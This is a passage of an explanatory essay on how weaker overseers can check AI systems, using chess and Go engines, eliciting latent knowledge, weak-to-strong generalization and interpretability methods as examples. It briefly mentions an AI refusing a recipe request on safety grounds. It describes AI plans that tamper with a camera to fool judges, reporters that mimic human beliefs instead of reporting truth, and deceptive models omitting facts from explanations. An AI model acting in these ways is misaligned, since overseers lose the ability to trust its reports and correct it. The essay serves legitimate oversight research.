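An end is something a system pursues even when it serves no other purpose. In an endnote, Ngo and colleagues say their definition of goals doesn't explicitly separate ends from means, but that on a strict reading only ends would count. AlphaZero's use of king safety wouldn't meet that standard, because it leaves its king in the centre when the search finds that this gives better chances, as in one of the puzzles the grandmasters studied. A concept's late arrival in AlphaZero is therefore evidence about when new means become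 available to a system, but only indirect evidence about new ends.

The distinction is less clear in practice, because the program has to choose moves before the result of the game is known. It chooses them using the value head's estimates, which can be wrong, as KataGo's were when its ring-shaped groups of stones were about to be captured.

Ngo and colleagues point out that if a system's estimate of reward is biased, better prediction can lead to worse results, because the system plans more competently towards the wrong outcome. More search somewhat reduced KataGo's losses to ring attacks, probably because a longer search more often reaches the capture itself, where what has happened is determined by the rules. A system that planned using only a learned estimate of what people want would never reach a point where its estimate could be corrected by the facts.

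Leela's apparent preference for safe play comes closest to a means that has become an end. It seemed to influence Leela's choice even in puzzles where a sacrifice would have won. But the policy head was choosing without any search, so a habit that works in most positions would explain this just as well. People also already had names for the concepts involved, such as king safety, long before.

A system with a harmless final goal could still do harm if its strategy rests on a concept its overseers lack, because they might approve each step without seeing where the steps lead. The game studies are closer to this case. A grandmaster fully understood that AlphaZero was trying to win, but before studying its lines could look at a position where it would play 9.Bg5 and not see the point of provoking a pawn move.

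### How different an AI's concepts might be

Researchers disagree about how far a very capable AI's concepts would differ from ours. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* (2024) explains why this matters for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Examining such a system's internal representations would help us understand it more easily if they weren't completely alien.

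Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AGI Ruin* that an AI doesn't build its thoughts from the concepts people use. He expects its thoughts to be extremely alien, so that translating the numbers inside a network would produce little that a person could follow. He includes this in a list of dangers, but says the list describes problems people are not on course to solve in time, and that he is making no strong claim about what is impossible in principle.

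John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, sets out the opposing view in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, most human concepts can be translated faithfully into a strong AI's concepts without the translation being extremely long. The idea is that some ways of dividing up the world are useful to any system that has to predict it, so different minds should arrive at many of the same ones.

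Wentworth thinks that almost everything depends on this hypothesis. If it fails badly, an AI can't reliably follow instructions, because it doesn't accurately represent what the words mean. An AI that wanted to keep humans around might replace us with something that fit its own concept of "humans" but required fewer resources. He would find a 99% chance of doom reasonable in such a world. He thinks there is about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right on this point.

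Yudkowsky's reply to the post is more moderate than the passage in his list. He wouldn't be surprised to find a distinct concept of electrons in an AI, because electrons are part of the world it has to predict. He expects larger differences in concepts about what one can do, and the largest in concepts that depend on the mind that has them, such as "easy to understand". An AI that never experiences effort might have no such concept, and he thinks human values depend heavily on concepts of this kind. He also suspects that he disagrees with others more about whether current training methods can reliably give an AI any goal its builders intend.

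One commenter on the post asked whether an AI without the concept "easy to understand" might also be bad at persuading people, since it might choose arguments that they couldn't follow. The same point applies to deception. To hide an aim, a system has to predict what its overseers will notice, so it needs a fairly good model of their concepts. It doesn't have to think in those concepts itself, but a successful deceiver would represent much of what people represent.

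Wentworth's hypothesis is about whether an AI has human concepts, while the argument about missing warnings is about concepts the AI has and people lack. Both could be true, because an AI could have all our concepts and many more. People might then be able to tell it accurately what it must not do, even if they couldn't describe everything it might want.

Board games provide mixed evidence on the hypothesis. AlphaZero learned many human chess concepts and roughly the usual piece values without seeing a human game, as one would expect if these concepts are natural for anyone who plays chess well. But KataGo misjudged rings and ELF OpenGo never fully mastered ladders, although beginners pick up both ideas quickly. Neither result is much evidence about the concepts for which Yudkowsky expects the largest differences. Chess concepts are about a board and the moves available on it, and AlphaZero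 has no use for a concept that depends on facts about its own mind.

Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, has a conjecture in which both sides could be right at different stages. Evan Hubinger describes it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), which he stresses is his own interpretation. In this account, the simplest models are easy to understand, but somewhat larger ones are harder because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused versions instead. As networks improve further, their concepts become clearer and more like ours. Olah had seen this in image classifiers, where the stronger InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. He expects the trend to continue until about human level, after which the concepts would still be clear but increasingly alien.

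AlphaZero's early training fits the first part of the conjecture. Probes for many concepts scored poorly at 16,000 steps and well by 64,000, as the program was becoming much stronger. There is less evidence for the later part. After about 100,000 steps, probes for Stockfish's material score became less accurate in AlphaZero's later layers, which McGrath and colleagues take as evidence that the two programs evaluate material differently. But the scores for many other concepts rose and then levelled off. Stockfish's formulas are also an imperfect record of human thinking, so AlphaZero could move away from them without moving away from human concepts. KataGo fits the conjecture badly, since it is far beyond human level and its evaluation of rings is confused. A network may have clear concepts for situations that come up often in training and confused ones for those that don't, whatever its overall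 strength.

Hubinger adds that the decline at the end may only reflect the limits of a human overseer. With help from other AI systems, people might be able to read a superhuman network's concepts for longer. This would also weaken the argument about missing warnings, which depends on a gap between what a system represents and what its overseers can represent.

Even if a system's goals depended on alien concepts, they might be harmless. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith argues that powerful systems with strange motives could plausibly behave at least as safely as current systems do. He compares them to image classifiers, which make mistakes no person would make but can still be reliable enough to use. KataGo partly supports the comparison, since its poor judgement of rings hardly matters in ordinary games, but an opponent trained to find the weakness beat it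 nearly every time.

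## What a weaker overseer can still check

An overseer who lacks one of a system's concepts can still see some of its effects. A spectator may not know why AlphaZero moved its queen back to c1, but can see who wins the game. How much the overseer can check depends on whether they need to judge the outcome of the system's choices, predict the choices, or explain them.

### Outcome, prediction and reason in one position

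*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) shows a position from a 2019 game between Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, and Viswanathan Anand, a former champion. Anand, playing Black, advanced a pawn to d4. Stockfish 18 would have advanced a pawn to c4. Unlike the 2016 version of Stockfish, Stockfish 18 evaluates positions with a neural network.

Anyone who knows the rules can tell who won a game, but one result is poor evidence about one move, because many later moves also affected it. An overseer could compare two moves, without knowing why one is better, by having a strong program play both sides many times from the position after each. Suppose Black would win 59% of games after c4 and 50% after d4, with no draws. With about 250 games from each position, the difference would be about twice its standard error. A computer can play that many quick games overnight.

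Predicting an engine's move is a separate skill from understanding it. Anand was looking for the best move and didn't choose Stockfish's, so even a former world champion can't always predict what Stockfish will play. A beginner with a copy of Stockfish can predict the move exactly without understanding it.

People can also know a reason and still predict badly. One grandmaster who studied AlphaZero's puzzles knew that space can be worth a pawn, but rejected AlphaZero's pawn advance because of a single reply. And a reason can sound right without being the one the system acted on. A commentator might say that c4 gains space when Stockfish's evaluation depended on something else.

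Outcomes are the easiest of the three to check in chess, but they are known only after the move. To stop a bad move, an overseer has to predict it, or at least its consequences. To know how the system will behave in unfamiliar positions, the overseer needs something close to the system's real reason for choosing a move.

### Why outcomes are cheap in games

The rules of chess define the result, games end quickly, and a computer can replay the same position as often as needed. The players also can't change what counts as checkmate. In Go, KataGo's value head could rate a position as almost certainly winning when its ring of stones was doomed, but that rating didn't change the final score.

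Few other tasks have all these advantages. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. People couldn't reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. Running it to find out might cause harm, and a flaw that matters only in rare conditions might not show for years.

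Experimental science falls somewhere in between. King (2026) argues in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that it suits AI well because "nature is honest", meaning that measurements may be noisy but are not deliberately misleading. This is an advantage over business or politics, but it applies only to the experiment itself. If the same AI also chooses the measurements and writes up the results, people see the outcome only through its report.

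### Eliciting latent knowledge

An outcome can also look good to everyone who checks it and still be bad. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, study this problem with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It works in three steps:

1. A network called the predictor takes what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
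2. People judge some of the predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate their judgements.
3. The AI searches for actions whose predicted video people would approve of, and carries them out.

Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. Some might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look perfect. To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its activations. Information that a system represents but doesn't show in its output is called latent knowledge, and the problem is to train the system to report it.

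An obvious approach is to add another output head, the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's activations. People train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues point out that two different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the same video. Their answers differ only when a person would judge wrongly, for example because the tampering is too clever to notice. If people mislabel some of the training cases, the human simulator fits the labels better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

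In a chess version, AlphaZero would have a third head trained on a club player's labels to predict whether Black's king is in danger.

| Position | What AlphaZero represents | What the club player believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White's queen and rook attack an exposed king | danger | danger | danger | danger |
| The king is well protected and White has few pieces left | safe | safe | safe | safe |
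| The king looks protected, but White can break through with a sacrifice | danger | safe | danger | safe |

If all the labelled positions were like those in the first two rows, the labels could not distinguish the two reporters, however many there were. In chess, the overseer could let a strong program play on from the third position and see what happened to the king. Waiting would not help in the vault, because the camera would keep showing a diamond.

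Christiano and colleagues look for any case, however unlikely, in which a training strategy could fail. In this case, they assume that both the predictor and the people reason with a simple kind of probability model. They say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. Their argument therefore shows that correct labels on easy questions can't guarantee an honest reporter, but it doesn't show that they usually produce a dishonest one.

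Probes of AlphaZero hint at the better result. McGrath and colleagues trained one to predict Stockfish's total score, and it behaved like a direct translator in the positions where it seemed to allow for a queen capture that its training labels left out. But the probe is a weighted sum, which may be too simple to imitate Stockfish's formula, so it had little opportunity to become a simulator. AlphaZero's activations also probably contain no ready-made prediction of what a person would say, whereas a language model very likely has one because it learns from human writing.

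Even a perfect translator could not translate a machine-only concept, because it maps what the system represents onto concepts the overseer already has. In a talk Gerlach announced on the Effective Altruism Forum, Christiano argued that eliciting latent knowledge would still go much of the way towards using powerful AI safely, even if it worked only for knowledge that is easy to describe to people. This is because an overseer often cares more about consequences than causes. Someone who learns that the diamond is gone can reject the plan without understanding how it worked, just as a club player could avoid a move after learning that it loses the queen.

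### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Direct translation would be easier if strong models tended to generalise beyond their supervisors' mistakes. To measure whether they do, Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, replaced the human supervisor with a small language model. One of their tasks used chess puzzles from Lichess, in which the model has to give the best first move:

1. They trained a small model on correct solutions. This was the supervisor, and its answers to new puzzles became the weak labels, mistakes included.
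2. They trained a larger model, the student, on the weak labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct solutions. Its score was the ceiling, meaning what the larger model could do with perfect supervision.

They summarised the result as the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, the student 30% and the ceiling model 45%, the PGR is 10/25, or 40%. The research group EleutherAI notes that a student that imitated its supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes, would score 0.

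Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but in chess the PGR depended heavily on the difference in size between them. It could exceed 40% when the student was only a little larger than its supervisor, but it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. For a given supervisor, the PGR also fell as the student grew, whereas on ordinary language tasks it rose. The chess trend is discouraging for anyone hoping that people could supervise a system far better than them at a game like chess.

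Burns and colleagues got better results by bridging the gap between supervisor and student in smaller steps. The supervisor trained a slightly larger model, which then labelled puzzles for a larger one still, with two intermediate models before the final student. Accuracy then kept rising with the student's size instead of levelling off. This method helped only a little on language tasks, and not at all when the models had to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer.

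The students also copied mistakes. On every task, many students agreed with their supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. If a supervisor is right on 30% of puzzles and the student gives the same answer on 50%, they must share a wrong answer on at least 20%. Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited training data, a student trained by plain imitation would copy its supervisor perfectly, and the PGR would fall to zero.

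"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" gives two reasons why real superhuman systems might be harder to supervise than the student models in its experiments, which were trained on a weaker model's labels. A future system will probably represent human behaviour well, so it may imitate a human supervisor's errors more easily than the students imitated a small model's errors. The students had also read human-written text, which contains examples of human-level performance on such tasks, but there would be no such examples of superhuman knowledge. In the chess experiment, the students were language models far below AlphaZero's level. The experiment measures how well weak labels bring out a skill, and a solved puzzle doesn't show what concept the student used.

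### Choosing which labels to trust

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and finds that the student's performance is limited mainly by the quality of the weak model and by the training objective. It recommends using a supervisor whose confidence matches its accuracy, and warns against training the student so long that it learns the supervisor's errors.

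Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, throw out the labels that are probably wrong. They train a small network to predict, from the weak teacher's activations, whether the teacher's answer to a puzzle is right. They then train the student only on the answers that this network trusts most. One of their teachers solved just 6.9% of the test puzzles, yet about 95% of the answers they kept were correct. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that students of different sizes solved after training on equal numbers of examples:

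| Student | Teacher's score | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 6.9 | 27.0 | 35.4 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 6.9 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| OLMo2, 7 billion | 28.5 | 37.0 | 41.2 | 52.9 |
| OLMo2, 13 billion | 28.5 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

Trusted labels worked at least about as well as correct solutions with the Qwen3 models, but fell well short of them with the larger OLMo2 models. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report that the largest OLMo2 student recovered 76% of what correct solutions achieve, measured from the 0% that every model scored before training. Burns and colleagues measure from the teacher's score instead, which would give 50% here.

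The starting score of 0% also makes the Qwen3 results look more impressive than they are. A 14-billion-parameter model has presumably learned some chess from its training text, so part of what it learned from the labels may have been how to answer. That would explain how a student could reach 38.1% on random labels from a teacher that is nearly always wrong.

The trusted labels contain better chess than the official solutions in only a few puzzles, where the official answer wasn't the best move. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the trusted puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official ones, the largest Qwen3 student scored 43.6%, almost the same as before. Most of the advantage therefore came from the choice of puzzles, which tended to be easier than average.

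They also repeated the procedure in a chain, using each student as the next teacher. The 14-billion-parameter model then reached 48.2%, compared with 44.1% when the smallest model taught it directly. Burns and colleagues also found that small steps between teacher and student helped.

The filter needs some puzzles with known answers, and it worked less well when applied to a different type of task. An overseer who lacks a concept may not have correct answers for the cases where the concept matters. In chess, an engine or the result of the game can supply them.

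### Testing whether an explanation carries over

Unlike labels, which show a student what to do, explanations are meant to show a person why. Press and Golubev devised a way to test explanations without relying on how convincing they sound. In their test, an explanation is a motif, a property that a position either has or lacks, written as a short computer program. If a motif explains why one move is better than another, it should usually be present in positions that follow from the better move and absent from those that follow from the worse one.

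They chose 100 positions from master-level games in which Stockfish rated one move clearly above another. For each, they had Stockfish play out several plausible continuations. A language model saw four positions that followed the better move and four that followed the worse one, and proposed up to three motifs. They then tried each motif on 24 positions the model had not seen:

- Eight followed the better move and kept its advantage, so the motif should be present.
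- Eight followed the worse move, so the motif should be absent.
- Eight began like the good continuations, but the player with the advantage then made a mistake and lost it. The motif should be absent here too.

The score is the lowest of the three success rates. One motif, "Black has a pawn on d6", separated the positions after the better move from those after the worse one. But the pawn was still on d6 after the later mistake, so it couldn't have been the reason for the advantage, and the motif scored badly.

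Stockfish's continuations spare the language model most of the calculation. This matters because *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that language models play decently in positions like those in their training data but have substantial weaknesses in other positions. The eight models still did poorly when Press and Golubev simply asked them for motifs, with average scores ranging from 3.1% to 17.3%. One motif from Anthropic's Opus 5 required only that each side have a queen and at least one rook, which remained true after every mistake.

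Their own method, BinProp, builds a collection of motifs in advance. A language model proposes a motif, and a program counts how often it occurs in 100,000 winning positions and 100,000 losing ones. Being ahead in material, for example, occurs in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, a difference of 56 percentage points. The program rejects motifs with a difference of one point or less, along with most of those that largely duplicate an existing motif, and returns the reason to the model. After 100 proposals, BinProp uses the motifs that do well both in general and on the example positions to explain a move.

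| Model | Asked directly | With BinProp |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% |
| Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3% | 21.4% |
| Average of all eight models | 7.9% | 23.5% |

BinProp improved every model's score, and it also improved scores in Go, but the scale is misleading. A motif that was present or absent at random would average about 35%, because the lowest of three counts of heads in eight coin tosses averages 2.8. Every score in the table is below that. Real motifs score lower because similar positions tend to share them, so a motif is often present in all eight positions in a group or in none of them, and it scores zero if that is wrong for the group. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing explanations than for judging how good any one of them is.

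Other evidence suggests that the test measures something real, though the human evidence is limited. Fifteen titled players compared pairs of explanations without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred the higher-scoring explanation in 60.8% of 232 judgements (95% confidence interval 49.8% to 71.5%), and in 77.5% on questions where all the players agreed. When Press and Golubev used collections of motifs to evaluate positions, evaluations from higher-scoring collections matched Stockfish's more often on which continuation was better.

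Motifs are attractive for a weak overseer because anyone can run one and see whether it holds. Part of one motif from GPT-5.5 requires that both queens remain, neither side has a bishop, the player has at least two knights, and the player's advanced pawns cluster near the enemy king. A person can check each of these conditions without understanding why they belong together.

Press and Golubev say their score doesn't show whether a motif reproduces the engine's reasoning. BinProp doesn't use Stockfish's activations. In the game between Carlsen and Anand, it finds properties that occur after c4 and not after d4, but Stockfish may have preferred c4 for some other reason. The method tests whether a reason predicts the engine's evaluations, so the overseer must already trust those evaluations. Its motifs also come from language models that learned human chess vocabulary, so BinProp is more likely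 to restate a machine-only concept roughly in familiar terms than to find the concept itself.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues propose giving a machine's concept its own word. A language model stores each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. They add a new word and adjust only its embedding until a prompt containing the word produces the desired behaviour. The model behaves exactly as before when a prompt doesn't contain the word.

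In one experiment, researchers trained a new word to represent what the language model Gemma rates as a good answer, which may differ from what people mean by "good". Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them, and the researchers trained the word to favor the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one. When they used the new word to ask for "extremely" good answers, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average. When they asked for the opposite, the average was 3.2. For a tiramisu recipe, the opposite of a good answer was a refusal on safety grounds, from which people can learn something about Gemma's idea of quality.

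A word like this lets people refer to a concept before they understand it. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that new words don't settle whether an explanation reflects what the model represents. They count a word as a success if people can use it to get something useful from the model. So the word helps people predict and steer the model, but they still have to work out its meaning from examples.

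In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for properties such as flattery and incorrect answers, and had models describe the words in ordinary language. They checked a description by putting it into a prompt and measuring whether it produced the same behaviour as the new word. Some descriptions passed because they used what they call machine-only synonyms, words that people see as unrelated to the concept but that affect the model in a similar way. The check therefore shows that a description produces the intended behaviour in the model, but not that a person would understand the concept from reading it.

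Training the word takes little cooperation from the model. Researchers fit the word to behaviour they have collected, so the model only has to show the behaviour in those examples and respond to the word consistently elsewhere. Asking the model to describe the word takes more cooperation, because the description has to be accurate and the check catches only descriptions that fail to produce the behaviour. AlphaZero has no language to add a word to, so applying the method to chess would first require a system that both plays and talks.

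### Having the model teach

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) define agentic interpretability as a model taking the initiative in helping a person understand it. Over a long conversation, the model learns what the person knows and adapts its explanations. For chess, they imagine a talking version of AlphaZero that teaches a concept called super_chess_37. The system might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, and choose puzzles just beyond what the player can already solve.

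The grandmaster who rejected AlphaZero's pawn advance could have asked such a tutor about the reply that seemed to refute the advance. A tutor might therefore teach concepts that the puzzles couldn't, but Kim and colleagues propose this without reporting an experiment.

The proposal depends on the model's cooperation far more than new words do. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it may be the wrong tool for a deceptive model, which can leave things out when it chooses what to explain. They think methods that inspect the network directly may be better suited to high-stakes safety questions. They also suggest combining the two, with researchers questioning a model while they change its activations and checking whether its explanations match the effects. This would make a false account harder to keep consistent, but only about the parts of the network that researchers know how to change.

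Even with an honest tutor, success would be hard to measure. Each student's answers shape the rest of the lesson, so researchers can't easily repeat a lesson or compare methods. In chess, they could at least test the student afterwards on new positions without the tutor's help. A better score would show that the student had learned to choose stronger moves, but not that the tutor had correctly explained why the system plays them.
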